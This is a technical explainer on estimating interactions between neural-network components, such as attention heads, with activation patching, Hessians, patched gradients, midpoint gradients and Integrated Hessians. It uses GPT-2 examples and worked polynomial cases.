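# Estimating interactions between neural network components with second-order gradients

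## Patching effects, interactions and the Hessian

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. Its basic experiment is to change one part and record how the output changes. Changing two parts at once often changes the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, and this difference is the interaction between them. Parts interact when one relies on the other or can stand in for it. Measuring every interaction directly takes a separate run of the network for each pair of parts, and a large network has a great many pairs. Second derivatives can estimate interactions with less computation, because they measure how the effect of one small change depends on another. There are several versions of this estimate, and they can give different results for the same pair.

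### Patching one component

The definitions are easiest to follow with an example. The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, correctly predicts this word.

GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each word position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the residual stream, a shared running sum of vectors, and add their outputs to it. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into logits, one score for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A component is any part of the model whose activation (the numbers it outputs) an experimenter can replace,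 such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer.

The experimenter also needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. For this sentence, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences of this type, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

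Activation patching compares two runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a contrasting one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build the contrast by changing the name in the second clause, which here gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the right answer is "John". The new sentence is as ordinary as the old one and differs by one word, so the differences in activation all trace back to who is giving the drink. The procedure is then:

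1. Run the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored corrupted value, let the later layers recompute, and record the metric.

The change in the metric from step 2 to step 3 is the component's patching effect. Patching a head that helps the model choose "Mary" lowers the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call patching in this direction noising. Denoising does the reverse, restoring clean activations in the corrupted run, and can identify different components. The definitions below all start from the clean run.

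### Patching two

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) connects patching to calculus by letting the strength of each patch vary continuously. The patch direction $\delta_i$ of component $i$ is its corrupted activation minus its clean one. The list $t$ has one number $t_i$ per component, and $F(t)$ is the metric on the clean prompt when $t_i\delta_i$ is added to each component $i$ and later layers recompute. $F(0)$ is therefore the metric on the clean run. Setting $t_i = 1$ and the other entries to 0 gives the ordinary patch, which moves component $i$ exactly to its corrupted activation. Values between 0 and 1 may put the model in states that no prompt would produce, but the metric is still defined there.

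Write $F(i)$ for the metric after patching $i$ alone and $F(\text{both})$ for the metric after patching $i$ and $j$. The exact pairwise interaction is

$$I_{ij} = F(\text{both}) - F(i) - F(j) + F(0).$$

This is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is also how much $i$'s effect changes when $j$ has its corrupted activation, and vice versa. For a serial pair, in which one component feeds the other, patching and $F(t)$ can give different results because a patch overwrites the downstream activation, while $F(t)$ only adds to it.

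Two toy circuits from Heimersheim and Nanda show what the sign of $I_{ij}$ means. Let the metric be 1 when the circuit works and 0 when it fails. In an AND circuit the output needs both components, so either patch breaks it and the second patch has no further effect: $I_{ij} = 0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = +1$. In an OR circuit one working component is enough, so the circuit fails only when both are patched: $I_{ij} = 0 - 1 - 1 + 1 = -1$.

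Trained models show milder versions of both. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary-and-John prompts, with three new names in each corrupted prompt. Patching head 6 of layer 8 lowered the logit difference by 1.214 on average, and patching head 5 of layer 5 lowered it by 1.082. Patching both lowered it by 1.793, less than the 2.296 obtained by adding the separate effects. The interaction is therefore $I_{ij} = +0.503$, the AND pattern. It arises because the layer-8 head, which steers later name-copying heads away from "John", depends on earlier heads, including the layer-5 head, for the information that "John" occurs twice.

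The OR pattern turned up in a different task, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing the output of MLP 1 by its average over corrupted prompts cost 0.374 of logit difference, and doing the same to MLP 2 cost 0.517. Doing it to both cost 1.107, so $I_{ij} = -0.216$. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues count a drop in the metric as positive, and their published interactions therefore carry the opposite sign.)

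In both cases the interaction is between a fifth and a quarter of the sum of the separate effects. Many pairs interact far less. The pair of heads above has the strongest interaction of 36 comparable pairs, and the weakest has an interaction of 0.004. The sign of an interaction also does not identify the mechanism by itself. Head 7 of layer 10 pushes the model towards the wrong name, so patching it raises the logit difference by 1.249. If head 6 of layer 8 has already been patched, the increase is only about 0.62. The interaction is $-0.630$, which has the sign of an OR circuit, although neither head is a spare for the other. Instead, the harm done by head 7 of layer 10 depends on the helpful effect of head 6 of layer 8, which is clear only when the interaction is read alongside the two separate effects.

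The choice of metric matters even more for interactions than for single patches. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote that most patching effects are "linear and additive in logit space". If effects add exactly, every $I_{ij}$ is zero. But suppose that two patches each take exactly 2 off a logit difference of 3.56, and together take off 4, and that we convert the results into the probability of "Mary" against "John" alone. The probability is 0.97 in the clean run, 0.83 with either patch, and 0.39 with both. The interaction in probability is therefore $-0.29$, and all of it comes from the nonlinear conversion of logits into probabilities. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer, which is also nonlinear in the logits because it flattens as the model nears certainty.

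### The gradient and the Hessian

Entry $i$ of the gradient of $F$ at the clean run is the initial rate at which the metric changes as $t_i$ moves away from zero. One backward pass computes every entry. Attribution patching uses entry $i$ as its estimate of component $i$'s patching effect, which assumes that the slope stays constant from $t_i = 0$ to $t_i = 1$. In terms of raw activations, the entry is the gradient of the metric with respect to component $i$'s activation, times $\delta_i$.

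The Hessian is the table of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for $i$ changes as $t_j$ changes. The diagonal entries are self-curvatures, $\delta_i \cdot H_{ii} \cdot \delta_i$, and describe how a component's slope changes along its own patch. The off-diagonal entries are cross terms, $\delta_i \cdot H_{ij} \cdot \delta_j$. Here $H_{ij}$ is the block of second derivatives with respect to the raw activations of the two components. A head in GPT-2 small adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream at each word, so the block for two heads at a single word has 589,824 entries. Multiplying the block by the two patch directions reduces it to one number.

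Computing that number doesn't require writing out the block. A Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by one chosen direction, and a second backward pass computes it by differentiating the gradient along that direction. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) states that a gradient returns the complete first-order map at a point, and a Hessian-vector product returns the change in that map along the chosen direction.

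A small polynomial keeps the quantities apart. Take two components and let

$$F(t_1, t_2) = 4 - 3t_1 - 2t_2 + t_1^2 + 1.5\,t_1t_2.$$

| Components patched | $F$ | Change from clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |

The interaction is $1.5 - 2 - 2 + 4 = 1.5$, and the gradient at the clean point is $(-3, -2)$. Attribution patching is exact for component 2. For component 1 it predicts $-3$, but the true effect is $-2$. The difference of 1 is half of component 1's self-curvature of 2. For the joint patch it predicts $-5$, the sum of the two slopes, but the true effect is $-2.5$. Of the 2.5 difference, 1 again comes from component 1's self-curvature and 1.5 is the cross term. The cross term is not halved because it appears twice in the Hessian, once in each order, which cancels the factor of one half in the second-order expansion.

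So a wrong first-order estimate for one component isn't evidence that it interacts with others, since its own curvature can cause the error. Component 2 has no self-curvature and a perfect attribution score, yet it still interacts. Zhang and colleagues show that in a real network, the single-component error is half the self-curvature plus a remainder. The remainder comes from changes in the curvature as the activation moves to its corrupted value.

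### The interaction as an average

In the polynomial the cross term and the interaction are the same number, 1.5. For a general metric they differ, and the exact relation takes two applications of the fundamental theorem of calculus. Hold every other component at its clean activation, and write $F(s, t)$ for the metric with component $i$ at $s$ and component $j$ at $t$. First regroup the four terms:

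$$I_{ij} = \big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big] - \big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of patching $i$ with $j$ already corrupted, and the second is the effect of patching $i$ with $j$ clean. Each bracket is the total change in $F$ as $s$ runs from 0 to 1, so each equals the integral of the slope $\partial_i F$ over that range:

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1 \big[\partial_i F(s,1) - \partial_i F(s,0)\big]\, ds.$$

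What stands inside the integral is now the change in a slope as $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Applying the theorem again, this time in $t$, gives

$$I_{ij} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial t_i\, \partial t_j}(s,t)\; dt\, ds.$$

The integral is over the square $0 \le s, t \le 1$, which has area one, so the exact interaction is the average of the mixed second derivative over that square. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same derivation for the interaction between one component and everything in the network that bypasses it.

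The double difference is older than language models and has several names. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020), which studies interactions between a model's input features, calls it the discrete mixed partial derivative and divides by the two step sizes, which are both 1 here. *Measuring the interactions among variables of functions over the unit hypercube* (2009) calls it the "volume" of a box under a function, because for the product of two variables it equals the box's area.

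The derivation requires $F$ to have continuous second derivatives. The usual components of a transformer, including softmax, layer normalisation and the GeLU and SiLU activation functions, meet this requirement, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. The derivation also requires the four runs to be the corners of one square. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) states the identity in a very different setting from neural networks, with the same condition that all four points lie on a single smooth surface. Two heads in the same layer meet this condition because neither receives the other's output.

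A Hessian taken at the clean run gives the mixed derivative only at the corner $(0,0)$, so using it for $I_{ij}$ means estimating an average over the square from one point. The estimate is exact when the metric is quadratic in $t$, because the mixed derivative is then constant over the square. The same is true whenever the metric is the sum of a function of $t_i$, a function of $t_j$ and a constant times $t_it_j$.

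Adding one term to the polynomial shows how badly a single point can do. Let

$$F(t_1, t_2) = 4 - 3t_1 - 2t_2 + t_1^2 + 1.5\,t_1t_2 - 2\,t_1^2t_2.$$

The new term vanishes whenever either component is clean, so it doesn't change the single-patch results. It also leaves the gradient and the Hessian at the clean point unchanged, with a cross term of 1.5. But the joint patch now gives $-0.5$, so the interaction is $-0.5 - 2 - 2 + 4 = -0.5$. The clean-point estimate therefore has the wrong sign, and this error can't be detected from the single patches or from any first or second derivative at the clean run. The mixed derivative is $1.5 - 4t_1$, which falls from 1.5 at $t_1 = 0$ to $-2.5$ at $t_1 = 1$ and averages $-0.5$ over the square.

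The error of the one-point estimate is always the average, over the square, of the mixed derivative minus its value at the clean corner. If the mixed derivative changes at a steady rate $a$ as $t_i$ grows and at rate $b$ as $t_j$ grows, the error is $(a+b)/2$, which in the example is $(-4+0)/2 = -2$. $I_{ij}$ is non-zero exactly when the effects of the two full patches do not add, so a zero does not rule out an interaction at partial patches. If the extra term were $-1.5\,t_1^2t_2$, the positive and negative values of the mixed derivative would cancel over the square and $I_{12}$ would be exactly zero, although the slope along each of $t_1$ and $t_2$ would still depend on the other.

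The identity also implies that an interaction cannot exceed the length of $\delta_i$ times the length of $\delta_j$ times the strongest curvature anywhere on the square. Corrupted prompts close to the clean one produce short patch directions, so the interactions are usually small. Results from GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task agree with this. The gap between a head's noising effect and its denoising effect is exactly its interaction with the rest of the model. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names in the prompt, the rankings of heads by these two effects had a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509. Measured interactions therefore depend on the pair of prompts as well as the model.

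### Counting the pairs

Among $n$ components there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its 144 heads form 10,296 pairs. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so its 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Each pair needs its own joint patch on each prompt. Averaging over 1,000 prompts, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for their selected pairs, would take more than 10 million joint runs to cover every pair of heads in GPT-2 small. Smaller components form even more pairs, with about 679 million among the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's MLPs. These counts include only pairs, but the effect of patching three or more components can include further terms that no pair contains.

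Researchers handle a table of this size in four broad ways. The averaged-derivative identity lets us compare them on a common scale, because each amounts to sampling the square differently.

- Repeat first-order passes. Compute the gradient on the clean run, patch component $i$, and compute the gradient again. The change in entry $j$ equals the mixed derivative averaged along one edge of the square. In the last worked example, patching component 1 gives the correct $-0.5$ by this route, and patching component 2 gives 1.5.
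- Average the Hessian. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee's Integrated Hessians is the best-known method of this type. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, the method integrates the mixed second derivative along a nested pair of paths from a baseline to the input, and its scores over all pairs add up to the total change in the output. Related methods average the Hessian over a spread of inputs, baselines or small perturbations.
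- Correct with a Taylor term. Keep attribution patching and add second-order terms at the clean run. Zhang and Wang add half the self-curvature to each component's score. For joint patches they point out that the cross terms enter as well, and they leave those out because the cross terms do not affect the ranking of components patched one at a time.
- Measure exactly. Run the joint patches and accept the cost, usually for a chosen set of pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take this course because the properties of the effects themselves are what they want to study, and an approximation would add errors of its own.

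## The case for first-order gradients

One backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes and gives the slope of the metric with respect to every component. Because gradients take so little computation, it makes sense to see how much we can learn from them before computing any second derivatives. The difference between gradients at two points carries information about interactions, which a single gradient at the clean run does not.

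### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching replaces $F$ with its tangent at the clean run:

$$F(t) \approx F(0) + \sum_i t_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(0) = \nabla_{a_i} F \cdot \delta_i,$$

where $a_i$ is component $i$'s activation and $g_i$ is its estimated patching effect. The procedure needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, one forward pass on the clean prompt and one backward pass from the clean metric. After that, the estimate for any component is a multiplication and a sum.

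Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* because exact patching needs a forward pass for every activation. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 1,200 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four. (Nanda moved clean activations into the corrupted run and took the gradient there, but the algebra is the same.)

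Nanda meant the method for exploration, where researchers rank components by their estimates and then check the top ones with exact patches. Ranking a component too low is a worse error than ranking it too high, because researchers may never check it, whereas ranking it too high only adds one unnecessary patch.

A tangent approximation should work because well-matched prompts differ in one detail, which makes each patch a small change. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates agreed well with exact patching for head outputs, for the queries, keys and values inside heads, and for most layer outputs, but poorly for the first MLP and the whole residual stream.

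Layer normalisation explains much of the failure on the residual stream. It rescales a vector to a fixed length, so lengthening the vector has no effect, and the derivative along that vector is zero. A single head's patch is usually almost perpendicular to the residual stream, as most pairs of directions in a 768-dimensional space are, so normalisation hardly affects the estimate. A patch to the whole stream can have a large component along the stream, and the first-order estimate of that component's effect is zero. The estimates were therefore bad even near the last layer, where Nanda had expected them to be nearly perfect.

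Nanda also expected good results for small shifts in attention, such as a weight moving from 0.3 to 0.7, and for components near the end of a circuit. Nanda expected problems with long chains of nonlinear layers and with attention weights that start close to 0 or 1, and wrote that the method "will neglect any interaction terms".

### How well the estimates held up

The first systematic test came from Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, who used Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated every neuron, or every head's query, key, value and output, as a separate component at each position in the prompt. They then compared attribution patching with four alternatives:

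- Brute force patches components one at a time in random order.
- Subsampling patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that contain a given component with the average of those that don't.
- Blocks patches fixed groups, then looks inside the groups with the largest effects.
- The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside groups.

The score was the total number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then check components in ranked order until the $K$ with the largest true effects were all found. Attribution patching clearly beat all four. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated, so it did not depend on carefully matched prompts. Most of the important components it missed had saturated attention or effects that cancelled along different paths. The improved method, AtP\*, recomputes attention weights to address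 the first problem and drops gradients layer by layer to address the second.

This benchmark is weaker evidence about interactions than it appears. Kramár and colleagues tested how well the methods ranked single components, but not how accurately they estimated the sizes of the effects. The three grouping methods also assume that effects roughly add, so attribution patching was mostly compared with methods that share its main limitation.

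Later work by Zhang and colleagues found that four components carried 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. On a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign, so patching a small sample exactly and adding its median error to the remaining estimates can reduce the error with little compute. On the neurons of Google's Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the mean error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to patch the top-ranked neurons exactly. The remaining error was around 1% of the total effect. A related correction carries over each component's average error from earlier prompts. It cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions, but raised it by 52% for one model on the Mary-and-John task.

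An even simpler correction is to multiply every gradient by the same number. *Mechanistic Tomography* tested this on a small transformer by changing several components together. At the larger of two patch sizes, the raw gradients explained 82% of the variation in held-out responses, and one fitted multiplier raised this to 96%. Eight exact measurements were enough for most of this gain.

The same work gives the best evidence that interactions can sometimes be ignored. An additive model of how interventions change Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals explained 98.3% of the held-out variation, and adding terms for pairwise interactions did not detectably improve it. But on GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John task, adding a term for the interaction between the heads that copy the right name and the heads that suppress it did improve held-out predictions.

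### A tangent has no interactions

None of these repairs makes a single gradient useful for measuring an interaction. The tangent predicts $g_i + g_j$ for the joint patch and $g_i$ and $g_j$ for the separate ones, so its estimate of the interaction is

$$(g_i + g_j) - g_i - g_j = 0$$

for every pair, in every model. A common multiplier leaves this at zero. The extreme case is $F = t_1t_2$, where both slopes at the clean run are zero and so are both single-patch effects, yet the joint patch changes the metric by 1. *Mechanistic Tomography* proves the general version: when both slopes are zero, neither gradients at the starting point nor first-order measurements of single components can identify the cross term.

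*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses "interaction" in a different sense. It builds an interaction graph by multiplying a source's activation by the gradient of a target's activation with respect to the source's activation. This gives a first-order estimate of how much the source contributes to the target, not an estimate of $I_{ij}$. If one component feeds another through a purely linear connection, and the metric is also linear, the graph can have a strong edge between them even though the mixed derivative of $F$ is zero. Two heads in the same layer have no edge between them, but they can interact strongly through later layers.

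### Patch one component, then differentiate

Gradients can recover interactions once we take them in more than one place. The exact interaction is the change that patching $i$ makes to $j$'s effect, and attribution patching can estimate $j$'s effect both before and after an exact patch of $i$. With $i$ in the first position and $j$ in the second, the difference is the patch-then-differentiate estimate:

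$$\hat I_{i \to j} = \partial_j F(1,0) - \partial_j F(0,0).$$

The first term is computed by patching component $i$, letting the later layers recompute and running a backward pass with the same patch directions as before. One such pass estimates the interactions between $i$ and all its possible partners. In GPT-2 small, 144 patched gradients and one clean gradient cover all 10,296 pairs of heads on a prompt. Each patched forward pass also gives the exact single effect of $i$ without further computation. In $F = t_1t_2$, where the clean gradient is zero for both components, patching component 1 raises the slope for component 2 from 0 to 1, and this increase equals the exact interaction.

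The estimate is exact in $i$, because the patch goes all the way to the corrupted activation, and linear in $j$. Its error therefore comes from $j$'s curvature, but most of that curvature can cancel. If $j$ has the same self-curvature whether $i$ is clean or corrupted, both attributions contain the same error and the subtraction removes it. What remains, to leading order, is

$$I_{ij} - \hat I_{i \to j} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\partial_j^2 F(1,0) - \partial_j^2 F(0,0)\big],$$

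half the change in $j$'s self-curvature that patching $i$ causes.

This formula explains the two different answers for the polynomial with the added term $-2t_1^2t_2$. Component 2 has no self-curvature whether or not component 1 is patched, so patching component 1 and differentiating with respect to component 2 gives the correct $-0.5$. In the other order, patching component 2 changes component 1's self-curvature from 2 to $-2$. Half of that change is $-2$, which equals the true interaction of $-0.5$ minus the estimate of 1.5.

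The order therefore matters, and it is better to patch the component whose effect is more curved. A sweep over every component gives estimates for both orders. If they disagree, the mixed derivative is not constant and at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both estimates use gradients along the two edges of the square that meet at the clean run, and both could miss the same change at the opposite corner, where both components are patched.

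In serial pairs, overwriting a downstream activation with a stored value stops gradients from flowing through it to earlier components. Adding $\delta_i$ to the activation instead preserves this gradient path and matches the definition of $F(t)$.

The idea comes from genomics. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* (Greenside, Shimko and colleagues, 2018) introduced Deep Feature Interaction Maps for networks that predict the behaviour of DNA, such as whether a protein binds to it. The method scores the importance of every letter in a sequence, mutates one letter, recomputes the scores and subtracts the new ones from the old. When the score is the gradient times the input, the difference in the target letter's score equals $\hat I_{i \to j}$ for a patch that sets that letter's input to zero. Greenside and colleagues chose this method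 because the computation it needs grows with the number of features, while measuring every pair directly takes computation that grows with the square of that number. They also noted that the score for a pair can change depending on which letter is mutated and which is scored.

The test used 60,000 artificial DNA sequences containing short patterns called motifs. A third of the sequences contained one motif, a third contained another, and a third contained both. The network had to pick out the sequences with both, which it did with 100% accuracy, so it must have learned an AND rule. Two further motifs appeared at random as controls. Only the pair in the AND rule received high interaction scores, both with plain gradients and with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the input with a reference. The test shows that the method can tell an interacting pair from pairs that don't interact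 in a network with one convolutional layer and one dense layer, but not that the scores have the right size.

For components of language models, the closest counterpart seems to be Nanda's suggestion for circuits in which several activations matter together. If a researcher knows all but one of them, patching the known ones first should allow attribution patching to find the last. Because the goal is only to find the missing component, the suggestion doesn't include subtracting the clean attributions, the step that isolates the interaction. Nanda gives no experiment for it. Exact patches have already shown one such interaction in GPT-2 small, where patching head 6 of layer 8 roughly halves the effect of head 7 of layer 10. A gradient taken with head 6 patched would estimate how the patch changes the effect of every other head in the same pass.

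### Gradients halfway along a patch

Gradients can also correct a component's self-curvature. Let $f(s)$ be the metric when component $i$ is at $s$ and the others are clean. Expanding $f(1)$ and $f(0)$ around the halfway point and subtracting gives

$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(\tfrac12) + \tfrac{1}{24} f'''(\tfrac12) + \dots$$

The second derivative cancels because it contributes the same amount at both ends of the patch. For component 1 of the polynomials, the slope halfway along the patch is $-3 + 2 \times \tfrac12 = -2$, which is exactly its patching effect.

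The second-order alternative adds half the self-curvature to the clean slope and also leaves a third-order error. Zhang and Wang bound that error by $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds the third derivative. The same reasoning bounds the error of a midpoint gradient by $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/24$, which is four times smaller, and the midpoint gradient doesn't require a Hessian.

The weakness is that each component needs its own halfway run. For a single component this makes little sense, since an exact patch needs only a forward pass and has no approximation error. Midpoint gradients are useful when one gradient serves many parts, such as all the neurons in a layer. But if every part moves halfway at once, the gradient also picks up interactions. Part $i$ then receives, to second order,

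$$g_i + \tfrac12 H_{ii} + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij},$$

where $H_{ii}$ and $H_{ij}$ stand for its self-curvature and its cross terms. In the first polynomial, both components get a score of $-1.25$. These add up to the correct joint effect of $-2.5$, but each component's own effect is $-2$. The joint midpoint has split the interaction of 1.5 equally between them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ran the most extensive test of midpoint gradients in *Whose Effect Is It?*, which mainly studies methods that learn which part of a model's state to patch. They used the effect of patching the whole state as a reference, and proved that the gradient taken halfway between the original and patched states estimates this effect with only a third-order error. They verified the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

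Tanyel and Ayvaz then tested the predicted errors at the last state before the output, where the true effect is known exactly because patching the state reproduces the other run's answer. Their test sets contained each pair of prompts in both directions. Averaged over the two directions, using gradients at the starting point is equivalent to integrating the slope with the trapezoid rule, and using gradients at the midpoint is equivalent to the midpoint rule. The midpoint error should therefore be about half as large as the starting-point error and have the opposite sign. Across thirteen models, the signs were opposite in 880 of the 882 cases where both errors were non-zero, and the median ratio of the errors was $-0.52$. They left out a fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, after seeing that its limit on logits made the approximation worse.

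The close match confirms the theory in the easiest part of the network, where only a normalisation and a linear map follow. It doesn't directly show that midpoint gradients remove self-curvature, because including both directions already cancels the second-order error of the starting-point gradients. The experiment therefore compares two third-order errors. For a single direction, the proof supports the cancellation, but this experiment doesn't test it. Midpoint gradients also aren't always more accurate in that case. On test sets without both directions, starting-point gradients were significantly more accurate on one task for each Llama model.

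A midpoint can improve the patch-then-differentiate estimate too. In the polynomial with the added term, we can patch component 2 and take component 1's gradient halfway along its own patch. The slope is $-2.5$ with component 2 corrupted and $-2$ with it clean, so the estimate is the correct $-0.5$ instead of 1.5. However, each target must be at its own midpoint, so one patched pass no longer covers all of $i$'s partners. Computing one gradient per pair takes more compute than running the exact joint patch.

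### Comparing attributions from the two runs

A tempting shortcut is to compute each component's attribution at both the clean and corrupted runs, with the same $\delta_i$, and treat the difference as its interaction with the rest of the model. This needs only one more backward pass. It looks like the gradient version of a sound comparison, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the gap between a component's exact noising and denoising effects is that interaction.

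With gradients, the comparison fails. Between the clean and corrupted runs component $i$ itself moves, and its slope changes along its own patch even if it interacts with nothing. For a quadratic metric and components that do not feed each other,

$$\partial_i F(1,\dots,1) - \partial_i F(0,\dots,0) = H_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} H_{ij}.$$

In the first polynomial, the difference for component 1 is $0.5 - (-3) = 3.5$, which combines a self-curvature of 2 and an interaction of 1.5. Component 2 has no self-curvature, so its difference is 1.5, which is correct. If we removed the interaction from the polynomial, the difference for component 1 would still be 2. Exact patching avoids this error because the noising and denoising effects both cover component $i$'s full path from one activation to the other, so its own curvature contributes equally to both and cancels.

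Avoiding the error with gradients requires keeping component $i$ at its clean activation when computing both attributions. For a quadratic metric, subtracting $i$'s clean attribution from its gradient attribution with all the other components corrupted leaves only the cross terms. But this needs a separate pass for each $i$ and gives only their sum. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in that sum, so a value near zero doesn't mean that $i$ acts alone.

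## The case for averaging: Integrated and expected Hessians

A Hessian at the clean run samples only one corner of the square that determines the exact interaction, so averaging second derivatives over many points should give a better estimate. The best-known averaging methods were designed to divide a network's output among its input features, such as pixels or words. Their points and weights suit that problem, and their averages usually differ from $I_{ij}$.

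### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients (IG) to measure how much each input feature contributes to a prediction. Let $f$ be the network's output, $x$ the input and $x'$ a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The attribution to feature $i$ is

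$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

This is the average slope for feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input, times the distance the feature moves. In practice, researchers average the gradient over points along the line.

Averaging helps when the output has levelled off. For example, $f(x) = 1-(1-x)^2$ rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline $x=0$ and $x=1$, but its gradient at $x=1$ is zero. Integrated gradients (IG) gives the correct total of 1 because it includes the steeper slopes nearer the baseline.

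The attributions to all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating the slope of $f$ along the line gives the total change in $f$ between the line's ends.

### Applying the method to itself

An IG attribution $\phi_i$ is a function of the input, so we can differentiate it. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) therefore applies IG again to $\phi_i$ and calls the result Integrated Hessians (IH). The score $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the IG attribution of $\phi_i$ to feature $j$, or how much feature $j$ contributes to the importance of feature $i$.

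The derivation has two steps. For two different features, the slope of $\phi_i$ with respect to feature $j$ at a point $y$ is

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial y_j}(y) = (y_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(y-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The factor $\alpha$ comes from the chain rule, because a small change in $y_j$ moves a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line by only $\alpha$ times as much. Next, we average this slope as $y$ moves from the baseline to $x$. When $y$ has covered a fraction $\beta$ of the distance, $y_i - x'_i$ is $\beta(x_i - x'_i)$, which supplies another factor:

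$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

Although this is a double integral, it only uses points on the line from $x'$ to $x$. Writing $u = \alpha\beta$ for the position on the line turns it into a single integral:

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 (-u\ln u)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\big(x' + u(x-x')\big)\,du.$$

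The weight $-u\ln u$ is zero at both ends of the line and largest about 37% of the way from the baseline. Its integral is $\tfrac14$, so IH multiplies a constant mixed derivative by a quarter. (This is half the coefficient that a correction to attribution patching needs, as Zhang and Wang point out.)

The self term needs the product rule, because feature $i$ appears both inside the integral and in the factor in front of it:

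$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta + (x_i - x'_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta,$$

with both derivatives taken at $x' + \alpha\beta(x-x')$. The first-order part means that a feature with a purely linear effect still gets a score on the diagonal. The self term is therefore a main effect and not a self-curvature.

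Completeness carries over to IH, so row $i$ of the table adds up to $\phi_i$ and the whole table adds up to $f(x)-f(x')$. Janizek and colleagues consider this essential, because without it the size of a score has no clear meaning. IH also gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, unlike methods that derive interactions from a network's first-layer weights.

### The XOR example

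XOR takes two on-off features and is high when exactly one is on. Janizek and colleagues used a network that computes XOR and is flat around all four possible inputs. The Hessian is therefore zero at every data point, and so is its average over the data.

With both features off as the baseline, IG also fails to show what happens when both are on. The output is the same as at the baseline, and IG gives each feature an attribution of zero. IH gives each feature a main effect of 5.48 and each of the two off-diagonal entries a score of $-5.48$. Each feature alone would raise the output, but the interaction cancels both increases. The four scores sum to zero, as completeness requires.

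IH finds the interaction and gives it the right sign, but the size of the score is harder to interpret. If the output is 0 when the features are both off or both on, and $h$ when only one is on, then the exact interaction is $0 - h - h + 0 = -2h$. The straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ doesn't pass through either point where the output is $h$, so another network with the same values near the line but a different $h$ would get the same IH scores.

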